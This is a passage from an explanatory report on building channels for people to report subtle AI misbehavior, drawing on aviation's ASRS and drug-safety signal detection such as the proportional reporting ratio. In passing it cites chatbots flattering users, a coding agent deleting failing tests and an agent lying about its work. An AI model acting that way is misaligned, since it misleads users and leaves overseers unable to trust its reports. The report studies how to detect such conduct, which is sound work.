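- It **reversed the logic**, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

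Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, after removing comments that reflected only personal preference. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

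| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The larger model fixed most of the planted errors without help, so a company could catch many errors like these by having a model revise its own answers. But feedback eliminated about two-thirds of the errors that would have remained. The smaller model gained much more. (The paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model's results on planted errors, which is a slightly smaller gain.)

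Even vague feedback helped a little. Told only that something was wrong, the larger model fixed 89.7% of the planted errors and the smaller one 59.5%, compared with 86.3% and 49.2% without feedback. These results come from a subset of the questions, and the larger model's gain is small enough that chance could explain some of it. Still, they suggest that a report can be useful even if the user writes only "this seems off."

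The model that planted the errors also generated the simulated feedback on them, with exact information about what was wrong. No user had to notice that the database command was missing its condition, or take the trouble to report it. The experiment therefore measures how useful a report is once someone has made it, but most subtle errors are never reported.

The results for real feedback avoid this problem but are less reliable. Human annotators agreed well with the AI checker on planted errors (kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The checker also assessed whether the revision did what the user had asked for. A model given the user's comment has an advantage on that test, even if the user was wrong.

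The last column of the table concerns a separate problem, whether a model can recognize a corrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without showing it the feedback. It should have preferred the corrected answer every time. For the larger model's revisions of planted errors, it did so in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise preferred the faulty answer or called a tie.

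The judge could detect the errors when nothing else differed. It chose the original answer over the faulty copy, which differed only in the planted error, at least 96% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, and the researchers found that the judge tended to favor improvements in style over corrections of substance.

This may explain why some earlier work found little value in user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a strong model either answer a question afresh or revise the old answer in light of the user's complaint. An automated scorer preferred the revision in only 19% of comparisons when it hadn't seen the complaint, and in 48% when it had, which is still less than half. Training on such revisions improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Some of the feedback may have been poor.

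If a company uses an AI judge to decide whether user reports are improving its answers, it could wrongly conclude that the reports are useless. The risk is greatest for the most valuable reports. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error on its own, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

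## How should a channel be built so that people report what merely seems off?

Most forms for reporting AI problems suit people who already know what went wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI companies, public databases, security agencies and others. The systems required between four and 20 fields, and the longest form had 53 in total. Four of the systems took only security vulnerabilities. Someone who just feels that a chatbot agreed with them too readily has little to enter on such a form.

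A shorter form would help, but repairs to the reporting chain work best in combination. In the invented antacid example, the channel captured 0.05% of the errors. That rate would rise to 1% if everyone who judged the answer wrong reported it, or if everyone noticed the error but the reporting rate stayed the same. With both repairs, it would rise to 20%.

The table groups possible measures by the step they would fix. Those marked "Proposed" are supported here by related findings, not by a trial in a reporting channel.

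| Step | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Show a second model's answer | Partly tested on AI |
| Noticing | Ask the question again from the other side | Proposed |
| Noticing | Show the cited source beside the claim | Proposed |
| Noticing | Ask the user again days later | Borrowed from hospitals |
| Noticing | Take reports from people who receive the user's work | Borrowed from aviation and hospitals |
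| Noticing | Recruit a standing panel of trained reporters | Proposed; a one-off version tried on AI |
| Judging | Accept "something seemed off" | Borrowed from aviation; vague feedback tested on AI |
| Judging | Name the subtle kinds of failure on the form | Proposed |
| Reporting | One click, with the conversation attached | Proposed; rating buttons tested on AI |
| Reporting | Confidentiality and protection from blame | Borrowed from aviation |
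| Reporting | Tell the reporter what happened next | Borrowed from hospitals and aviation |

### Help at the moment of doubt

A user who hesitates over the antacid answer could press a button that puts the same question to another company's model. If one answer is two hours and the other is four, the user can report the disagreement without knowing which is right. In one trial, physicians diagnosed better when they were shown a traffic-light rating from three other models along with the chatbot's accuracy score, but the trial didn't measure reporting.

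The button should show where the two answers conflict. A user who is only asked to pick the better answer may choose the more polished one, as the AI judge often did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment.

If the problem is flattery, a second opinion may also be flattering. The button could instead resubmit the question from another person's perspective, in a new conversation with memory turned off. The would-be restaurant owner would then see how the chatbot assesses the same plan when it is presented as a brother-in-law's. Some users already do this by hand, though the method misses many cases.

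If an answer cites sources, the product could show the cited passage next to the claim. This might help careful readers, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rarely deferred to a wrong answer when they thought no citation supported it.

All of these checks depend on the user already having a doubt. In the coding experiment, most participants who missed a defect were confident there wasn't one. A product could run the checks automatically on subjects such as drug doses and interrupt only when the answers conflict, though false alarms would soon lead users to ignore the interruptions.

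### Asking later, and asking other people

Many users can judge advice only after they have followed it. If the user had agreed beforehand, a chatbot could ask a week later how things turned out. Hospital researchers who interviewed patients learned of harm that was missing from the incident reporting system. Some Claude users came back unprompted to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

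Following up with users works best when the result comes quickly and has an obvious cause, such as a program that crashes. A restaurant may take a year to fail, and the cause may be roadworks rather than the chatbot's advice. People who still believe something false will answer that everything went well. Some people also won't want a chatbot to bring up their medication again.

Another approach is to ask the people who see the results. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. Similarly, in an emergency department, healthcare staff identified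 most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified some that staff had not. (A bird in the engine is also much easier to notice than a wrong interval, so nobody should expect 91% for AI.)

For AI, the counterparts of air traffic staff are people like the pharmacist who receives the prescription, the colleague who reviews the code or the opposing lawyer who looks up the case. They often know more than the user and have no reason to be swayed by a pleasing answer. But they may not know that AI was involved, and they can't click a button in a conversation they never saw, so they need a public form that doesn't require an account. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is open to anyone and covers any general-purpose AI system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a working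 demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organizations.

A company or public body could also recruit a panel to look for problems. Its members might be 200 pharmacists who each check ten AI answers about drugs a month, or ordinary users who have learned to reverse the framing of a question. Longpre and colleagues point to a one-off precedent at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, where participants tested a model against a description of what it was supposed to do, filed structured reports and could take disputes to an independent panel. Deliberately looking for flaws suits errors and deception, but a panel checking for flattery would need people who bring their own plans and quarrels, because testers have no pride at stake in a restaurant plan they invented for the test.

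### Accepting a hunch

Users who notice something odd often dismiss it, thinking that the guidance may have changed or that the chatbot may have information they don't. They will not file a report if the form asks for proof of error or harm.

Aviation has long accepted reports of hazardous situations as well as unsafe events. FLARE-AI also takes any flaw, hazard or incident, so reporters don't have to know which they've found. But it begins with a yes-or-no question about whether the flaw has already caused harm, which the restaurant owner can't answer yet. When Longpre and colleagues had security researchers report flaws they had found earlier, one complaint was that some questions had no "unknown" option. The team says it fixed such problems. If experts needed that option to describe flaws they already understood, ordinary users will need it more.

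A hunch has some value even without an explanation. In a test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models fixed somewhat more of the planted errors when told only that something was wrong.

The form could also tell people what counts. Hospital staff report falls, which hospitals often train them to report, far more reliably than catheter infections. Alongside the usual reasons such as accuracy and tone, a form for subtle misbehavior could offer these:

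- It agreed with me too easily.
- It says it did something, and I'm not sure it did.
- It left out something important.
- It kept pushing an opinion.
- Something seemed off, but I can't say what.

This proposed list will skew the reports, because people will report more of whatever it names. If a company adds "it agreed with me too easily" in March, complaints about flattery will probably rise in April even if the model hasn't changed. The company should therefore change the wording rarely and record each change. The list also won't get people to report flattery they enjoyed, however it is worded.

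### What one click should send

The person who receives a report needs facts that the user doesn't have. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the person was using it (such as through a website or inside another product) and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Someone using a shopping assistant may not know that there is a model, let alone which version. The software has this information, so it should attach it, along with the conversation, once the user agrees. Attaching the conversation also partly repairs the last step in the chain, because "antacid advice seems off" is much more useful when the reader can see the advice.

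Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. But ease isn't enough, because a thumbs-down button is about as easy as reporting gets, yet Google's developers rarely pressed it even when annoyed, and some chatbot novices didn't know they could give feedback. Longpre and colleagues found that even AI researchers were often unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes.

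One remedy is to offer a way to report where people already complain. If a user types "are you sure?" or "that's not what I asked", the product could show a small link labeled "Send this to someone who can check it". This is also only a proposal, and the link would have to appear sparingly so that it doesn't become another prompt to dismiss.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

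The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened, online or on paper. Their name and address go on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
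3. If the report needs closer study, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes all identifying information, returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report.
5. The anonymous version goes into a public database.

ASRS keeps reporters' names confidential for as long as its analysts need to ask questions, then removes the names. This allows the phone call in the third step, which would be impossible with an anonymous form. It also avoids keeping a permanent record of names, which would frighten people off.

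Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The returned strip carries the date, so the pilot can prove the report was filed on time.

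Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While Accascina was flying in California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. Accascina heard permission to enter a busy block of controlled airspace when the controller had said to stay out, and briefly flew through a corner of it. Nobody was hurt, and Accascina reported the incident to NASA, which had no power to punish and no commercial interest in the outcome.

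ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. The volume of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. It doesn't prove that flying became safer, for the same reason that it doesn't for English hospitals.

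That gain gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they know about, but they can't report mistakes they never learn of.

ASRS has also proved hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and that some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. ASRS may have fared better partly because the FAA involved the aviation industry in its design early on.

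### Copying the system for AI

Shrishak would use the aviation model to encourage the developers, designers and deployers of AI systems to share their near misses, including how they prevented serious harm. Suppose a company checks its logs, finds that its coding agent deletes failing tests, and stops a faulty release in time. Under Shrishak's proposal, it would tell other companies, which could then check their own agents. No user could have made that report. But the proposal is about companies, and by itself it doesn't give the restaurant owner a place to report a problem.

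Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join as readily as airlines did. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI also causes harm in many industries at once, so far more parties would have to take part. Labor unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close relationship between AI companies and their regulator might also make the public suspect that the companies control the regulator.

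In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the exchange as a way for organizations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that the plan offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is counting on companies to share information as they already do in cybersecurity, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". The plan is mainly about security, so it probably wouldn't cover ordinary flattery by an AI.

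Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organizations would run SAFE themselves and governments would only observe. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons, and says the company whose system failed should not alone decide what is safe to publish. A commenter on the article doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies the immunity that pilots get.

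Ordinary users hardly need immunity, because they have broken no rule. It would matter more to an employee who pasted a chatbot's mistake into a client's contract, or a lawyer who discovered after filing that a cited case was made up. An employer could promise not to discipline staff who report such errors promptly and, like the FAA, make exceptions for deliberate misconduct. Such a promise would not stop a court from demanding the report. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in lawsuits.

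These people also need somewhere to report without giving their name to the AI company or their employer. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports.

Finally, people need to know that somebody read what they sent. In English hospital trusts, reporting was somewhat higher where staff said they heard about the changes that followed. ASRS returns the strip and has published a monthly newsletter of lessons since 1979. An AI company could send one message to everyone who reported the same antacid error, explaining that the answer was wrong, what the correct interval is, and when it fixed the model. People whose reports were mistaken should get a reply too, since they now distrust a correct answer about their medicine. The hospital correlations were weak, so replying may not increase reporting much.

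### Seven choices, and why punishment needs its own channel

Wei and Heim draw on nine industries to reduce the design of a reporting system to seven dimensions. The last column of this table shows one possible set of choices for subtle misbehavior, not their recommendation.

| Dimension | Options | A choice for subtle misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
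| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Users and people who see their work report to an independent body, which informs the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous |
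| What happens afterward | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Share the findings and publish the lessons |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. If a company voluntarily tells a regulator about a near miss and is fined for it, it will not do so again. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another through which citizens can prompt a regulator to act.

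This argument is strongest when people report on themselves, as pilots do. A chatbot user, by contrast, reports on somebody else, and might even be more willing to report if the company could be fined. Wei and Heim themselves note that letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety, especially where regulators can act on the reports.

But the threat of punishment can still affect the company that receives the reports. Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Such a company might make its report button harder to find, or avoid writing down what it learned from a complaint. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest in incident reporting. An independent recipient would help with both problems, because reports would no longer be lost if the company neglected its own inbox.

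### A form for the restaurant plan

Suppose the restaurant owner shows the plan to a friend who runs a café. The friend notices that it includes no money for rent in the months before opening. The owner goes back to the conversation, where the chatbot had called the plan "bold and well thought out", and clicks "Something seemed off". A short form could look like this (the answers are invented):

| Question | Answer | Who fills it in |
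|---|---|---|
| What seemed off? | It agreed with me too easily. It left out something important. | User, required |
| What happened? | It praised my budget. A friend saw that I had no rent for the first four months. | User, optional |
| What made you doubt it? | Someone who knows the subject told me. | User, optional |
| Did you act on it? | Not yet. I was going to quit my job on Friday. | User, optional |
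| What may we read? | This conversation, without names or my address. | User, required |
| May we ask you again later? | Yes, in a month. | User, optional |
| Product, model version, date, settings, whether memory was on | Attached | Software |
| Kind of failure, likely cause, severity | Left blank | Expert, later |

The owner has to pick a reason and decide what to share, but doesn't have to say whether the chatbot was sycophantic, which would require a comparison the owner hasn't made. The third answer is useful because it gives the source of the doubt, and a doubt that came from a café owner deserves more weight than one that came from a bad mood. The fourth answer shows that this was a near miss and that the friend prevented the harm.

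The existing templates ask for much more. Sidhu and colleagues describe two of them and include their own, from a 2026 workshop:

| Template | Some of what it asks for | What the restaurant owner could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | How people used the system, how autonomous it was, who suffered harm, and causes in the data, model or system | Whether the data or the model caused the flattery |
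| CSET, a Georgetown University research center | Technical documents on the model and its data, and whether the harm is reversible, avoidable or frequent | Nearly all the technical part, and how often it happens |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Name, dates, model and version, intended use, type of harm and suspected causes | Model version, intended use, suspected causes and the end date |

The OECD template has 29 fields, though Longpre and colleagues count only seven as required. Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the reporter's name and at least one type of harm, with no option for "none". It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, so a report about a chatbot that normally flatters users would have no end date.

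The comparison is a little unfair, since these templates are meant for companies and authorities as well as the public, and Sidhu and colleagues say little work exists on supporting voluntary reporters who lack technical knowledge. Their template also has features worth copying. It lets reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, asks them to describe what the system did without explaining why, and allows a follow-up report. The short form could be the first report, and an expert could complete the longer template if the case turns out to matter.

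### Floods, private data, campaigns and unpaid work

An easy form that accepts hunches will attract many mistaken reports. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and users report a tenth of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. The company gets ten valid reports and 99 mistaken ones. If the model improves until only 0.1% of answers are wrong, the company gets one valid report and about 100 mistaken ones. These rates are invented, but the share of mistaken reports will grow as the model improves in any channel where people report correct answers at a steady rate.

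The volume of reports could also be daunting. If one in 100,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025 had filed a report, OpenAI would have received 5,000 a week. ASRS received about 2,040 a week in 2023 and had two analysts screen each one. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad criteria can bury real threats under low-priority reports. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events and making reports of milder ones voluntary.

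That division suits subtle misbehavior, provided that the voluntary part stays broad. A company can avoid reading every hunch by having software group similar reports and experts read a random sample, along with every report about subjects such as medicine. Requiring users to be sure of a problem before they can complete the form would reduce the number of reports, but it would exclude the ones that the channel exists to collect.

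Attached conversations create a harder problem. The restaurant plan contains the owner's savings, and a conversation about a quarrel contains secrets the roommate never agreed to share. Users could choose which messages to send, but whether a reply is flattery may depend on something said 20 messages earlier. Removing names isn't enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data treated this way. Destroying the originals, as ASRS does, would limit the damage but make old cases harder to reopen. FLARE-AI by default stores nothing on its servers and lets people download their reports and decide who gets them. It also directs people who find child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because even sending it as evidence may be illegal.

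An organized group could flood the channel with reports. Campaigners who dislike a chatbot's answers on immigration might all tick "It kept pushing an opinion". Anonymity and a form that asks for no evidence make this harder to detect. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without access controls, people could abuse a system that sends reports to many organizations. The best protection is to treat reports as reasons to investigate, not as votes. If experts rerun the attached conversations and find no slant, 10,000 complaints should carry no more weight than one. If they do find a slant, it doesn't matter that the reports came from a campaign. For the same reason, a company should not train directly on raw reports, the way OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks before the GPT-4o update.

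The last objection is that relying on user reports makes customers do the company's quality control for free. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of form-filling, which is why FLARE-AI aims to send a single report to all of them. Even a short form is hardest for the people least able to help, such as a patient who turned to the chatbot because they didn't understand the leaflet. A company that answers millions of medical questions can afford to pay some pharmacists to check the answers.

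## How do scattered, vague reports become a finding?

Suppose the restaurant owner's report reaches an employee who can read the whole conversation and confirms that the chatbot praised a budget with no rent in it. Chatbots vary their answers, and perhaps nine times out of ten this one would have mentioned the rent. One report can show that a chatbot gave a certain answer, but not how often it does so or whether it started doing so recently.

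If 40 similar reports arrive in a month and that is more than usual, bad luck becomes a less likely explanation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that users began complaining of worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company found it hard to tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered three infrastructure bugs.

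The number of reports needed to establish a finding depends on how unusual the problem is. In 1961 a doctor named McBride wrote to the Lancet to ask whether other readers had seen severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took thalidomide. Such defects were so rare that a few cases were alarming. Flattery by AI models is common, so a company learns almost nothing from a few cases of it.

### Sorting and grouping

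*Triage* means sorting incoming reports by what they show and how urgently they need investigation. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI industry has no standard categories for this, so two companies may file the same complaint under different headings.

Drug regulators have a rule for grouping vague reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats two medical terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient without a specialist's help might not know which to choose. By that rule, "It agreed with me too easily" and "It left out something important" could often go in one group, because a user whose chatbot praised a plan and ignored its main flaw might choose either.

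The company also has to group reports by what the user was running. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained of different problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three unrelated changes, none of which altered the underlying model. One changed how much effort the model put into reasoning. Another introduced a bug that made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to be less wordy, which, together with other prompt changes, made its code worse.

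Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like what Anthropic called "broad, inconsistent degradation". Sorting the complaints by model name alone would have mixed all three problems. The version, settings and date attached to each report might have helped separate them, though nobody has tested this.

### Reproducing the behavior

Once the reports are in groups, somebody has to check whether the behavior happens again. In a forum thread called *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, OpenAI's support staff asked users who vaguely felt the model had gotten worse to reproduce the problem in a new coding session and send in the session's identifier. That is a reasonable request for a programmer, but the restaurant owner would probably give up.

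The company can do the work itself if it has the conversation, but it needs to run it more than once. If a fault appears in 5% of replies, a single rerun will miss it 95% of the time. With 60 reruns, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Even 60 reruns of the same conversation can't show whether the praise is flattery, because the plan might deserve it. The company should also run the version in which the plan belongs to a foolish brother-in-law, and run both versions on the previous model. If the chatbot praises the plan in 80 of 100 replies when it is the owner's and in 30 of 100 when it is the brother-in-law's (invented numbers), it is responding to whose plan it is. People should read at least some of the replies, since AI judges can overlook valid corrections.

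Users may be right about a problem even when developers can't reproduce it. In the Claude Code case, neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its automated tests reproduced the problems at first.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated complaints of decline and found some smaller issues and shifts in behavior, but no conclusive large cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a separate account by an outside developer, describes a fault that the developer reported in January 2026. The fault had been in the product since October 1, before the team published its findings. The developer's report included the cause, steps to reproduce the fault, and measurements, and a fix followed the next day. One report this detailed can be more useful than many vague ones, but few users could write it.

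### One incident or a thousand?

Counting defects can give a very different total from counting near misses. If a model gives the same wrong antacid interval to 1,000 people, an engineer has one defect to fix, but a regulator who wants to know how much harm the error could do has 1,000 near misses to count.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, which represented two harms, and 12 entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were about individual people, but others were broad accounts, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

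By contrast, the OECD's press-based monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but many were duplicates or general stories about chatbots. After removing these, Mengesha and colleagues were left with three individual cases.

When 1,000 reports describe the same defect, a company can record one defect and list under it the number of reports, the number of people who reported it, and an estimate of how many conversations it affected. Engineers can then see what to fix, and the estimate helps them decide how urgently.

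### A ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, most of which could have another cause. Regulators receive too many reports to study one by one, so they look for *disproportionate reporting*, where a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of those on other drugs.

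A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. To use it on AI complaints, replace the drug with a new model version and the side effect with a type of complaint. Here is an invented example:

| | Complaints of unwarranted agreement | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| Earlier versions | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/1,000) / (100/10,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

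Unwarranted agreement makes up four times as large a share of complaints about the new version as of complaints about earlier versions. Comparing the raw counts, 40 and 100, would be misleading because people have had longer to file complaints about the earlier versions.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers, gives two usual tests for whether a ratio deserves attention. One requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The other test requires at least three reports (sometimes five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The European Medicines Agency used the second test, with a minimum of three reports, in a study of its own database.

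The example passes both tests easily, with a chi-square of about 63 and a confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.7. If the new version had received only 25 complaints, one of them about agreement, the PRR would still be 4, but the interval would run from 0.6 to 28 and the result would fail both.

A company that compared 20 types of complaint across five versions would make 100 comparisons, and two or three would probably pass the second test by chance. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but if the company set the threshold too high, it would find real problems late or never. The European Medicines Agency prefers to control false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a higher ratio could rule out real side effects that raise a patient's risk only modestly.

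The agency also keeps a list of serious events that medicines often cause, and its reviewers examine those events whatever the statistics show. An AI company could do the same for reports that a chatbot told someone to stop their medication, or that an agent lied about its work. Someone should read those reports without waiting for a high ratio.

### What happens after a signal

A high ratio is a reason to read the reports, because the formula treats each report as independent. It can't detect whether one furious customer sent 30 of the 40, or whether all 40 came from a single company that had told the chatbot to be encouraging.

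The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* stresses that a signal doesn't show that a medicine caused the problem. The agency's safety committee may decide that no action is needed, or ask for more monitoring or a new study. It may also recommend changing the leaflet or urgently restricting the medicine. An AI company could likewise rerun the conversations, warn users, change the system prompt, or withdraw the version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

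Some evidence suggests that this screening works for drugs. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports a European Medicines Agency study in which statistical screening could have detected about 54% of important safety issues earlier than routine methods did. The agency recommended using screening and routine methods together.

Patients' vague complaints may also contain early warnings. A new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France in March 2017, and the press began reporting side effects in July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) analyzed a patient forum and found the phrase "side effects" eight times in 2016 and 183 times in 2017. The researchers concluded that a signal was detectable from May. But they knew what they were looking for, and the peak came between August and January, after the press reports had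 begun.

No developer, regulator or researcher seems to have published a case of applying the PRR, or a similar ratio, to complaints about AI, though companies may do so privately. Anthropic mentions in its accounts that complaints became more frequent but describes no statistical test.

### Missing denominators

The closest published work applies public health methods to incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues separate three reasons why a count might rise: people report more, people use AI more, or each use does more harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well press-based counts track actual incidents. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so the researchers compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers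 used each series to classify how the risk was developing, the two classifications agreed hardly more often than by chance.

The PRR doesn't solve this problem, because it is calculated only from reports. It leaves out people who were flattered and didn't complain, and those who used the chatbot without trouble. It can even rise because a model has improved. Suppose people use the new version as much as the old ones and still make 100 complaints about flattery, but the company has fixed other faults, so all other complaints fall from 9,900 to 2,400. Flattery now accounts for 100 of 2,500 complaints, or 4%, and the PRR is again 4.

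An AI company can guard against this better than most drug regulators can, because it knows how many conversations each version has had and can calculate complaints per million conversations alongside the ratio. It still won't know how many users noticed a problem but didn't report it.

### What publicity does to the numbers

News coverage can sharply increase the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. They found six a month before any coverage and 79 a month during four months when television news featured patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

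The researchers attribute the increase largely to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. But some patients may have had a real problem and first connected it with the drug when they saw the news. The report counts can't separate these explanations.

The same thing could happen after a scandal about a flattering chatbot. Users who had never thought about sycophancy would start to see it, sometimes correctly. But an AI company can check this in a way a drug regulator can't, because a news story can change how a patient feels but not a conversation that has already taken place. Investigators can rerun old conversations and read a random sample from before and after the story. If the replies are equally flattering, the change is in the users rather than the model.

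Publicity can also hide a later problem. Suppose a scandal added 1,000 flattery complaints about the earlier versions in the example. Flattery would then account for 1,100 of their 11,000 complaints, or 10%. The new version's 4% would give a PRR of 0.4 and look like a large improvement, even though 4% is four times the earlier versions' share before the scandal.

### When every version has the same fault

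The PRR finds differences between versions. If 30% of the complaints about the new version and 30% of those about every earlier version concern flattery, the ratio is 1, just as it would be if the share were 1% everywhere. This limitation matters most for sycophancy, which Cheng and colleagues found across the 11 models they tested. A sudden jump like the one in GPT-4o might produce a high ratio, but the ordinary flattery that existed before and continued afterward would not.

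Drug researchers may miss that a new cancer drug damages the heart if they compare it only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. They can widen the comparison to all medicines. An AI company could similarly include complaints about its rivals' chatbots, if the rivals would share them, but those chatbots probably flatter people too, so flattery might still not stand out.

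Side effects that resemble common illnesses are also hard to find through reports. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which many people have anyway, so doctors were less likely to suspect the drug. The drug-safety review cites research suggesting that a search of health records and insurance claims could have revealed the danger about four years before the reports did.

A slow change is easy to miss too. If flattery's share of complaints grows by 10% with each release, every comparison with the previous release gives a PRR of 1.1, which may not look worth investigating. After ten releases, the share is 2.6 times its starting level. Comparing each release with a fixed old version would expose the drift, but not the flattery that was already in the old version.

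## How can misbehavior that nobody reports be found and counted?

A ratio calculated from complaints leaves out flattery that users enjoy and deleted tests that customers never discover. To find these, someone has to review conversations that nobody complained about, as hospitals do with patient records.

Five methods don't depend on a complaint:

| Method | What it can reach | What it tends to miss | Status |
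|---|---|---|---|
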